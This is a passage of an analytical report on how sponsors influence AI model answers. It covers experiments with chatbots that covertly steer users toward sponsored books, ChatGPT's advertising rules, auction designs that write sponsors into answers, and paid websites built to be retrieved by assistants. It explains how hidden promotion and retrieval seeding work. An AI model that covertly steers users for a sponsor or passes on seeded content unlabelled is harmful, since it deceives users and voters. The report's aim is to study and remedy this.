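The book experiment is consistent with the idea that a conversation hides slant better than a page of search results, even though people detected the least on the search page. That page barely changed what they chose, so there was little influence to detect. The concealing chatbot doubled the rate of sponsored choices compared with blind choice, yet the share of people who reported bias was within the margin of error of the share on the search page. Five features of conversation might explain why it allowed much more influence at the same level of suspicion, but the evidence for them is uneven.

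A chatbot can steer users without hiding the alternatives. In the book experiment, the rival books stayed on the screen beside the sponsored one, and most people still followed the chatbot. A results page displays competing sources next to each other, while a written answer can leave them out entirely. Leaving them out might make steering stronger or harder to notice, but Salvi and colleagues did not test a chatbot that showed only the sponsored book.

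A chatbot also gives its answer in a single voice, which many people trust. Of the 179 participants in the study by Tang and colleagues, 120 tended to trust the chatbot, usually because it seemed accurate and helpful. In the book experiment, people enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page but were no more confident in the book they had chosen. They did not choose the books placed first clearly more often with the neutral chatbot than with the search page, as they should have if trust alone were enough to sway them. Trust seems to matter mainly when the text is written to persuade.

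The best-supported explanation is that chatbot replies do not separate advice from promotion. Users can learn to skip advertisements on a results page because they are separate items, but a single paragraph in a chatbot's reply can both answer the question and promote a product. People therefore saw brand names without realising that they were advertisements. A "Sponsored" label marks the product but not the caveats about its rivals, which may explain why it had so little effect here, though a fuller disclosure worked better in an experiment described later. Providers can separate advice from promotion by keeping advertisements outside the answer, as discussed in the next section.

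Assistants also give different people different answers. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. If two users compared their answers, each could attribute the difference to their own circumstances, though nobody in these experiments made such a comparison. Search engines and social media also personalise their results, so assistants differ from them only in degree. Personal information added little to political persuasion in Britain, so it may be more useful to a sponsor for hiding the sponsorship than for persuading people.

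Finally, a journalist can photograph a campaign poster or save a web page that everyone sees, but an assistant's answer normally leaves no public record and exists only in the user's chat history and the provider's files. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because the researchers had every transcript and knew which products were sponsored. Someone reading a single conversation without knowing which products were sponsored could not have told a sponsored caveat from an honest one. Tang and colleagues similarly note that their participants could not tell whether a brand appeared because of the training data or a payment. Users can save and share their conversations, but a saved answer doesn't show what the assistant would have written without the sponsor.

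## Advertising in ChatGPT and the promise of independent answers

On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to some users in the United States. Unlike the hidden promotions in the experiments above, each advertisement sits in a labelled box below the answer, and the software that selects it is separate from the model that writes the answer. OpenAI bases this design on a principle it calls "answer independence", the promise that advertising does not affect the text of ChatGPT's answers. The promise has not changed since February, but many of the rules around it have.

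### How an advertisement reaches a conversation

ChatGPT shows advertisements to people on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month at launch. It does not show them to subscribers on more expensive plans or on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18. Free users can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

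OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, explains how OpenAI matches ads to conversations. An advertiser supplies a headline, a short text, an image, a link and "context hints", which describe the conversations where the product might be relevant. OpenAI's software compares these with the topic and apparent purpose of the current conversation. If the user has left personalisation on, it may also draw on past chats and saved memories. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the ad auction.

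The auction is relevance-weighted and second-price. In the usual version, the software multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the advertiser with the highest result wins. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

ChatGPT has no access to an advertisement unless the user chooses to share it and ask about it. However, the advertising system can use ChatGPT's replies, as well as the user's questions, to select advertisements, so an answer that mentions mattresses can lead to an advertisement for one.

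### Political advertisers and political conversations

One of OpenAI's two rules about politics bans political advertising. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits advertisements for or against candidates, parties and referendums, and advocacy on matters such as taxes, climate policy or immigration enforcement. It also prohibits all advertising by government bodies, including public service announcements.

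The other is a placement rule, which keeps all advertisements out of certain conversations. An advertisement for running shoes below a draft campaign speech would break the placement rule but not the ban on political advertising.

OpenAI states the placement rule more broadly to users than to advertisers. Its help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says that ads are not eligible to appear near politics. The policy for advertisers has an entry on political content, which covers advocacy, persuasion, campaigning and mobilisation, and a separate entry on conversations that focus on contentious social, cultural or identity issues. A passing mention of such a subject does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible for ads.

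Suppose a user asks what rent control does. The help page's wording implies that no advertisement should appear, but the policy's wording leaves it unclear, since the user is asking for information, not campaigning. Companies that run property-listing sites may advertise as long as they don't show particular listings, so an ad for one of them might appear below the answer. The ad would not breach the ban on political advertising and need not affect the answer, but the company would still have a commercial interest in rent control.

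### How the rules have moved

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) set out the terms of the launch. The table compares them with later rules.

| Matter | February 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Logged-in adults on Free and Go, United States | Free and Go users in more than 40 countries, and some people who are not logged in |
| Which of several advertisements comes first | The most relevant | Relevance and the advertisers' bids both count |
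| Conversations about health, law and money | No advertisements near regulated topics such as health | Allowed, unless the conversation is personally sensitive |
| What advertisers receive | Total views and clicks | Aggregate figures that also cover what users do after a click, such as buying or signing up, plus any messages a user sends them through an advertisement |
| Effect on answers | None | None |

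The third row shows the clearest retreat. In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default when users ask for medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted that the launch announcement still contained the old assurance months later, even though OpenAI had updated the page three times to announce new countries.

OpenAI also expanded the list of permitted advertisers. Approved American companies can now promote health insurance, hospitals, dietary supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans, and OpenAI began allowing lawyers to advertise in August. Advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair are still banned. OpenAI still doesn't show advertisements to users who disclose a serious illness or serious financial hardship, but this protection depends largely on whether its software can distinguish a person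 comparing loans from a person in trouble. The experiment with payday lenders suggests why that distinction matters, though in that experiment the promotion was inside the answer.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the expansion of advertising to 31 European countries, a week after launches in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The initial offer in the European Economic Area and Switzerland did not include personalised advertisements.

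In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced visual advertisements, which show several images from one company while the user waits for ChatGPT to generate a picture and disappear when the picture is ready. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), from the site Newsroom America, also describes "Negative Phrases", which let some advertisers set narrow limits on where their advertisements appear, and pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check for advertisers what content their advertisements appear next to. These tools help brands avoid awkward conversations but do not check whether a brand has affected the answer.

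OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), dated 15 October, let the company change the format, placement, size and labelling of advertisements. OpenAI promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep them away from unsuitable content, and an advertiser who complains can get at most a credit or a replacement, if OpenAI thinks one appropriate. Users are not a party to this contract. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also rewrite headlines and translate text to make an advertisement more relevant.

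### Sponsored Agents

OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published on 16 September 2026, announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an advertisement starts a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. According to Choi (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, the test involves some American advertisers, and users can ask the agent about a product's specifications or uses. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat.

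Trade reports from before the launch describe how a company might set up an agent. According to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, OpenAI's software reads the company's website and compiles a profile, including common customer questions, and the advertiser then adds its own instructions. The advertiser therefore writes part of a system prompt. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* reports that the agent can also draw on product lists and data tools.

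Anyone could tell the original box from ChatGPT's answer because the box did not hold a conversation. A Sponsored Agent is an advertisement that answers questions inside the same app, so users have to rely on its label and on remembering that they clicked. OpenAI's policy forbids advertisements that copy ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice closely enough for users to mistake them for part of the product. An agent that chats inside ChatGPT necessarily copies some of its functionality, so preventing that mistake depends mostly on the label.

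The book experiment gives some reason to doubt that it can, since a warning and labels did not clearly reduce how often people chose sponsored books. But that chatbot guided people through a whole catalogue of sponsored and unsponsored titles. Someone who has clicked on a company's advertisement knows that the agent represents the company and probably expects a sales pitch. It is unclear whether people still have that in mind ten messages later.

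Sponsored Agents literally preserve answer independence because they don't change ChatGPT's own answer, but they weaken advance review. OpenAI can check a headline and an image before anyone sees them, but it can't do the same for replies the agent writes to each user. The advertising terms make the advertiser solely responsible for AI-generated output.

Under the present ban, no campaign can buy such an agent. If OpenAI lifted the ban, the product would be much like the chatbots that changed voters' opinions of candidates in the Canadian and Polish experiments, except that users would have to click first.

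### What outsiders have measured

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees the advertisements. The underlying study appears to be *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which the three wrote with Ro Encarnación and which Communicate Online summarises in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and ran more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. They collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, roughly one advertisement for every 35 conversations.

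Accounts that represented poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get advertisements. The odds fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. These reductions compound, so the odds would be nearly two-thirds lower in a neighbourhood where the median income was $50,000 higher. The reason is unclear from the study. It might be advertisers' targeting, the value the system assigns to different audiences or the simulated conversations themselves. The study found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

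The researchers also found that the advertisements were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", as OpenAI had promised. This finding can't establish that the answers would have been the same without advertising. Testing that requires comparing answers produced with and without the suspected influence.

On 23 July, SE Ranking, a marketing-software company that sells ad tracking for ChatGPT, gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts, and ChatGPT showed an advertisement in response to 25.94% of them. This rate is far higher than in the simulated accounts, presumably because every prompt related to buying. Of the advertisements, 14.35% were off topic, meaning that they were no closer in subject to their own prompt than to a random one. The off-topic share ranged from 2.6% for pets to 54.2% for news and politics.

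In that last category, 28.76% of prompts returned an advertisement. Search Engine Journal explains that this probably doesn't breach the placement rule, because many of the prompts asked about newspaper and newsletter subscriptions and the leading advertiser was a direct-mail company. SE Ranking did not publish the prompts, so nobody else can check how many concerned an actual political question. The mismatch between the prompts and the advertisements may mean that few permitted advertisers have anything relevant to offer in this category.

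One of SE Ranking's figures is more relevant to answer independence. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that the advertiser was also a cited source in ChatGPT's answer in 3.63% of placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of its search engine. If payment did not buy citations, the overlap should be low. But a relevant company might earn a citation on its merits, and interpreting either percentage requires knowing how often the same companies are cited when they aren't advertising.

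### Designs that would put sponsors inside the text

Providers could technically put advertisements inside the answer, and researchers have proposed several ways to sell influence over the text. In one group of designs, advertisers bid for a passage. The software retrieves candidate advertisements much as it retrieves web pages, an auction picks one, and the model works it into the paragraph. In sponsored summaries, the model writes a single text about several advertisers and gives more prominence to those who bid more. In the most fine-grained designs, which auction individual words, each advertiser's model proposes the next word and the software blends the proposals according to the bids. In a design by Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, cited in *NaiAD* (2026), the model drafts several complete replies and favours those worth most to the advertisers, and the payment rules reward honest bidding.

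Suppose an assistant without OpenAI's ban on political ads auctions one sentence of its answer about high rents. The software scores each sponsor's proposed sentence for relevance.

| Sponsor | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' association | $4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Tenants' union | $2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The builders win and pay $3, because 3 × 0.6 equals the tenants' score of 1.8. If relevance alone had decided the winner, the user would have read the tenants' sentence.

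Now suppose the same two sponsors bid to influence each word, with weight proportional to their bids, so the builders get two-thirds and the tenants one-third. After "Cities should", the builders' model gives "build" an 80% chance of coming next, and the tenants' model gives it 20%. Weighting these by the bids gives 60% (two-thirds of 80 plus one-third of 20), compared with 50% if the bids were equal. No sentence comes from one sponsor alone, so the provider could not single out a paid part to label.

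*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark built on human preferences, has people compare versions of advertisements inside AI assistants' answers. They choose which version reads more smoothly, which is easier to notice, which better preserves the usefulness of the answer, and which seems less manipulative. These goals can conflict, since an advertisement that reads smoothly may be harder to notice.

Advertising can also reach an assistant's answers through outside programs, known as MCP servers, that supply the assistant with tools and data. Some of these servers already place advertisements in the results that the model reads before it answers. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 addresses where MCP servers respond and measured the advertisements in their results. A model may ignore these advertisements, but if it doesn't, paid content that the assistant's provider never sold can reach the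 answer. OpenAI's promise about its own advertising would not obviously cover that case.

### What other providers have chosen

Google brought advertising to AI-generated answers before OpenAI did. According to Maier and colleagues, it extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by that December. Anthropic took the opposite approach, and its Super Bowl campaign took jabs at advertising, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT, sparking industry backlash*. Companies often revise these plans, so the entries below are dated.

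| Provider | Choice | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertisements in AI Overviews since 2024, and later in AI Mode | Labelled, but they can appear within an AI Overview as well as above or below it |
| Microsoft | Advertisements in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023 | Labelled and below the answer |
| Meta | Since December 2025, uses chats with Meta AI to choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | The chat informs advertising elsewhere |
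| xAI | Elon Musk announced in August 2025 that marketers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions | Closest to a sponsored answer |
| Perplexity | Sponsored follow-up questions from November 2024; phasing out advertising by February 2026 | Sponsors paid for the question, while Perplexity's model wrote the answer |
| Anthropic | Promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising | No sponsored links or paid mentions |

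A provider that keeps advertising out of its assistant still has commercial interests, since it sells subscriptions and lobbies governments. But users can check Anthropic's promise more easily than OpenAI's, because a single advertisement would break it.

### Free access and lasting incentives

OpenAI argues that it needs advertising to help pay for computing power. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion, with far larger spending ahead. Advertising lets people who would never subscribe use better models for longer, and the ad-free version of the free plan shows roughly what they would lose without it. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its promise of independent answers, since an assistant known to sell its answers would lose users to rivals. In March the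 company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it took these measurements itself, before it introduced Sponsored Agents.

Critics doubt that OpenAI will keep its promise of independent answers when it has an incentive to please advertisers. *Advertising Will Change AI*, from the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second group of customers with more money than users, and that the developer will end up serving them. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that in 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) asks whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business.

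Advertising is not yet central to OpenAI's business. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August, about a twentieth of the company's total for 2025. Keeping the promise of independent answers therefore still costs the company fairly little, but that cost may rise. The trade publication AdExchanger reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue within four years, and notes that Meta took 17 years to earn that much from advertising.

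The ad formats are changing too. In its August announcement, OpenAI planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and in the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, a company representative wanted advertisements to be "very native". Native advertisements resemble the content around them. John Battelle, who writes about the technology business, had anticipated this in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), noting that OpenAI promised independent answers while reserving the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach users.

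The critics have the stronger argument about incentives, but they have not shown a ChatGPT answer that an advertiser changed. The record since February supports both sides, because OpenAI relaxed its rules on health, money and law within months but has kept its ban on political advertising.

OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's answers. It could still train ChatGPT to steer conversations toward purchases in general without technically breaking this promise. Its incentive would be that those conversations attract better-paid advertisements. Comparing the free plan with and without advertisements would not necessarily reveal the steering, because both versions might run on the same model and so have the same tendency.

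## Paying for the sources assistants read: Israel's contract with Clock Tower X and partisan news sites

OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers what advertisers buy from OpenAI, but a sponsor can instead pay someone else to publish web pages for assistants to find and use. The assistant's provider earns nothing from this and may not know the sponsor exists. Israel's government has paid for pages with this aim. American political groups fund sites that look like local newspapers, and these also reach assistants' answers, whether or not the groups intended it. Assistants have cited both kinds of page, but it is much less clear whether the pages changed their answers.

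### How generative engine optimisation works

Generative engine optimisation grew out of search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank high in search results. Search optimisers want people to click on a page, but an assistant can fetch the page and pass on its content without the user visiting it.

The fast route runs through retrieval:

1. The sponsor guesses what people will ask and publishes pages that match. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, found articles on an Israel-funded site with titles such as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?"
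2. The publisher makes the pages easy for software to find and classify. One American site described below labels its articles as news in its source code, which human visitors normally never see.
3. When a user asks a related question, the assistant's search returns a limited number of pages. The sponsor's page has to be among them, so ordinary search optimisation still matters.

All this can happen within days of publication. The influence lasts only while the page keeps ranking, and a provider can end it by excluding the site.

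The slow route is through training data. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collect the sponsor's page. A provider may then include it in the training text for its next model, which might come out many months later. If the model learns a claim this way, it can repeat it without any search or link, and the provider can't remove the claim by blocking a website. However, other training text on the same subject can weaken the page's influence.

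For the campaigns described here, the evidence mostly supports the fast route, retrieval. Dnevni avaz's *Umjetna inteligencija pod pritiskom* (2026), from a Bosnian newspaper, reports that content from Israel's network of sites has also entered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The content could therefore reach models by the slow route, training, but a provider may filter it out. There is also little of it. A few hundred blog posts are about one ten-thousandth of the 3.1 million documents in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state-media text. Retrieval doesn't require that much content, because a single page can shape an answer if it ranks well for an unusual question.

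### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

On 18 September 2025, Brad Parscale registered a new firm, Clock Tower X, as an agent of Israel. Parscale had run the digital side of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and was later a manager of the 2020 one. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025), the contract was worth $6 million and ran to the end of that year. The money came through the advertising group Havas, which also acted as intermediary for two other new American firms working for Israel.

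Much of the contract was for ordinary publicity. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reports that the stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80% of the content tailored to Generation Z. Clock Tower X also planned to work its messages into the Salem Media Network, a conservative radio network. More unusually, the firm promised "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

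GPT is OpenAI's family of models, but here it seems to stand for assistants in general. The phrase doesn't specify how text would reach them. Axios and the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft both took it to mean text for training models. It fits text that assistants retrieve through web search at least as well, because the contract also paid for monthly search optimisation campaigns, as Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clock Tower X allegedly hired by Israeli government to create pro-Israel content* identifies the tool for this work as MarketBrew AI, which helps make content more visible online. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using front websites to manipulate search engine results.

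The contract's measures of success had little to do with assistants. They included at least 50 million impressions a month (the number of times the content appeared on someone's screen) and "sentiment movement" among the people it reached. Neither measured whether chatbot answers changed, and Clock Tower X could meet both targets through social media alone.

The contract has since grown to $46.5 million, nearly eight times its original value, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026). The firm also used the money for much other work, so the total doesn't show how much was spent on influencing assistants, and the websites themselves may have cost little. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises a Time magazine investigation which found that Parscale had built a network of paid influencers. *Ex-Trump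 Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) traces payments from Israel through Parscale to a web of right-wing businesses.

The sites' articles mix framing with contested factual claims. Within days of the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026, the sites began publishing a coordinated stream of articles. Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) describes pieces that presented the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights and linked anti-war protesters to funding from the Chinese Communist Party. Drop Site News describes another article claiming that most journalists in Gaza had ties to terrorist organisations.

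Most of these sites average a few hundred unique visitors a month, which Drop Site News takes as a sign that their real audience is software. The low traffic and the wording of the contract together make this interpretation convincing, though low traffic alone would prove little, since many websites fail to find readers.

Clock Tower X is not Israel's only contractor for this kind of work. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes how the Hanover Institute, an Israel-backed think tank, published nearly 14 reports a day on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism, using technology designed to get content cited by AI tools. A company called Piro runs the institute, and YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) describes the reports as largely written by AI. 404 Media found an invoice showing that Havas paid Piro $100,000 for two months'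 work, on top of earlier payments (*Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*). If the invoice covers the whole cost of those months, a sponsor can fund this kind of work for far less than the $46.5 million in the Parscale contract.

### What foreign-agent registration discloses, and to whom

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 lets people do publicity and political work for foreign governments as long as they disclose it. An agent must register with the Department of Justice and name its foreign principal, the party for which it works. Agents must attach every written contract, the terms of every oral one and all later changes to the form on which Clock Tower X (2026) registered its June agreement. They must also label what they distribute and file copies of it. Anyone can inspect the filings in Washington or online, according to a notice on the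 forms of the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

Clock Tower X has disclosed a lot. In *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, Poulson counted roughly 100 filings since September 2025, which revealed nine brands the firm publishes under. By mid-June 2026, the numbering of the firm's filings of distributed material on the U.S. Department of Justice's list had reached 155. One filing shows a page from the site Allyvia favouring a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel, with a notice that names Clock Tower X as the distributor and the State of Israel as its client. Poulson found such a notice in the footer of each site.

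Parscale has a reasonable defence against the charge of secrecy. Journalists could report the contract's price, its promise about GPT and the names of the sites largely because the firm had filed them. A reader who scrolls to the bottom of an Allyvia page can learn who paid for the article.

A person who asks an assistant about nuclear cooperation with Israel probably won't see the notice in the site's footer. Search software typically passes selected passages to the model, and the footer is unlikely to be among them. Even if the model receives the footer, the Act doesn't require the assistant's answer to include the notice. The Act requires the agent who distributes the material to label it, and a provider whose software finds the page is not working for Israel. The user sees a sentence in the assistant's own voice, perhaps with a link to a site they don't recognize. To find the sponsor,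 they would have to open the link and read the footer, or already be suspicious enough to search a government database.

The June form in the database names Havas Media Network as the foreign principal, so someone who looked only at that entry would see an advertising company listed but no government.

### Whether the answers changed

Several assistants have cited Israel-funded material. According to Calcalist, Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited the site with the question-like titles when asked about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. YAC News reports that Microsoft's Copilot did too. Drop Site News analysed chatbot queries and training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis concluded that Parscale's campaign was working. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) mentions one of the queries, which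 asked whether more military cooperation would benefit the United States. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" in getting AI systems to use its sites but declined to provide data.

A citation shows that the sponsor succeeded in getting a page into an answer, but not that the page changed the answer. The assistant might have made the same point from another source, or cited the page as one side's view. The wording of the question also matters, because a query that closely matches an article's title is likely to bring up that article. To establish an effect, a researcher would need to ask the same questions many times with the sponsored sites available to the search and again with those sites blocked, then compare what the answers emphasise. The reporting on Israel's campaigns relies instead on citations and archived pages.

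Li and colleagues' work on disputed territories comes closest to such a test. Models' answers moved toward one country's claims when the models drew on that country's state media. This makes it plausible that one of these pages would influence an assistant's answer when the assistant retrieves little else. How often that happens to real users is unknown.

Israel seems dissatisfied with the campaign. Ynet quotes an Israeli complaint about Parscale: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse". Wullman also notes that Israel's standing with Americans kept falling. But public opinion is a poor measure of the campaign's effect on chatbots, since Americans get news from Gaza in many other ways and support for Israel might have fallen further without the websites.

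### Partisan news sites in election answers

Domestic groups can also fund sources that assistants read, with less disclosure. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven assistants about elections and collected 168 answers. It checked them for citations of twelve sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, that resemble local newspapers but have political backers. Its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one of the 168 identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source mentioned in the text, though other links may have followed at the end.

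| Assistant | Answers citing a partisan site | Approximate count out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

Each assistant gave only 24 answers, so each percentage could be off by nearly 20 points in either direction. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the assistants in between could easily be due to chance. The overall rate also depends on the questions. NewsGuard's prompts involved the twelve sites it had chosen, so a voter who asks about an election in general would probably see these sites less often.

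Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period. A search has more chances to find a publisher that produces more pages, so the gap doesn't necessarily show political bias in the models.

The money behind the sites is easiest to trace in Alaska, which had a close Senate race. The Juneau Independent, a real local newspaper, identified American Independent Media as the organisation behind The Alaska Independent and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, as the one behind The Alaska Navigator. The newspaper also had to explain that it had no connection to the similarly named Alaska Independent. Donors to such organisations help pay for articles that an assistant may later cite like any other local report, and they can do so without dealing with OpenAI or Google, or even having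 heard of generative engine optimisation. Voters still can't tell from the two organisations' names who their donors are.

The Alaskan example also suggests how fast this can work. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, less than four months before NewsGuard published its audit. A model that cites such a new site almost certainly found it through a search, since training a new model usually takes longer.

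In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reports that NPR tested ChatGPT with questions about competitive U.S. House races, including which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site labels its articles as news in its source code, but it has published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

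The Beacon is one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat in a competitive district. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Each candidate also has a second site, with opinion articles that urge people to vote for them. The security firm VisionHeight identified a larger group of 37 sites, including the ten sites in this network, that promotes mostly Democrats for a range of offices.

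NPR could not find out who runs the sites. JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, one of the candidates they promoted, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats both denied being behind them. Foreign-agent registration would not reveal the sponsor if the sponsor is American. An Israeli website with a notice in its footer discloses more about who is behind it than the Kalamazoo Beacon does.

A company that runs partisan American news sites can also work for a foreign government. Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, reports that Starboard, which runs a network of conservative news sites, registered as an agent of Israel in late October for a $500,000 influence campaign. If such a company used its sites for a foreign client, readers might see a familiar American outlet and not think to look for a foreign sponsor. Shaw's report doesn't establish that Starboard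 planned to target assistants.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The Pew Research Center notes that NewsGuard is also launching a news chatbot, which uses only sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable and shares revenue with them. The company therefore gains when people distrust the sources that other assistants use. Its choice of sites and questions deserves caution for that reason, but NPR used a different set of sites and got a similar result for ChatGPT. Neither test measured whether anyone believed the answers or voted differently.

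### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

Researchers disagree about why assistants cite such pages. The argument began with Russia's Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some hold that the network exists to publish so much text that assistants pick it up, and that its appearance in answers shows the method works. A 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review attributed the citations to gaps in coverage instead. An assistant that searches for an obscure claim may find little except the sites that spread it, and will then cite them whether or not anyone intended it to.

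The two explanations lead to different remedies. If seeding works even on well-covered subjects, providers have to detect and exclude the networks. If gaps in coverage are the cause, more reporting by credible outlets would help, and so would an assistant that tells users when it has found too little information.

Some evidence suggests that partisan or paid-for sources can have more influence on topics that few other outlets cover. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which models with web search checked factual claims. Nearly 99% of the sources they cited had a credible rating from NewsGuard, and they cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact most often. Fact-checkers had presumably already covered many of those claims. Few reporters have compared the affordability plans of every candidate in a Michigan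 district, so 16 stories can have a large effect on what assistants say about that topic.

Assistants are also not obviously worse than search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots repeated or failed to challenge false narratives less often than search engines returned only false information on their first page. For the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did, as one would expect if assistants mostly repeat the sources their searches find. The rate can still be high. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 35% of their answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled sources such as China's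 Global Times or Russia's RT.

How a provider selects its sources evidently matters too, because Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT cited in the House races, although both companies faced the same shortage of local reporting. Gaps and seeding can also work together, because a sponsor who understands gaps will look for unanswered questions and write pages for them. The Israel-funded articles with question-like titles fit this pattern. Gaza is among the most heavily reported subjects in the world, though, so a sponsor writing about it probably has to aim at narrow questions, such as whether a particular accusation is true.

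### Labels on cited sources

One proposed remedy is for assistants to label cited sources that have relevant commercial or political ties, which they could do even if the publishers were unwilling to disclose them. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that the ethical thing for the publishers of the House sites to do would be to disclose their funding, or at least that the sites are part of a linked effort.

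Labeling links looks feasible now for sites run by registered foreign agents. The Department of Justice publishes their filings, and Clock Tower X's brands appear in its own. A provider could keep a list of the sites' web addresses and add "published on behalf of the State of Israel" beside any link to one of them. Users would then see a disclosure that is already public. Labeling quickly becomes harder beyond such cases.

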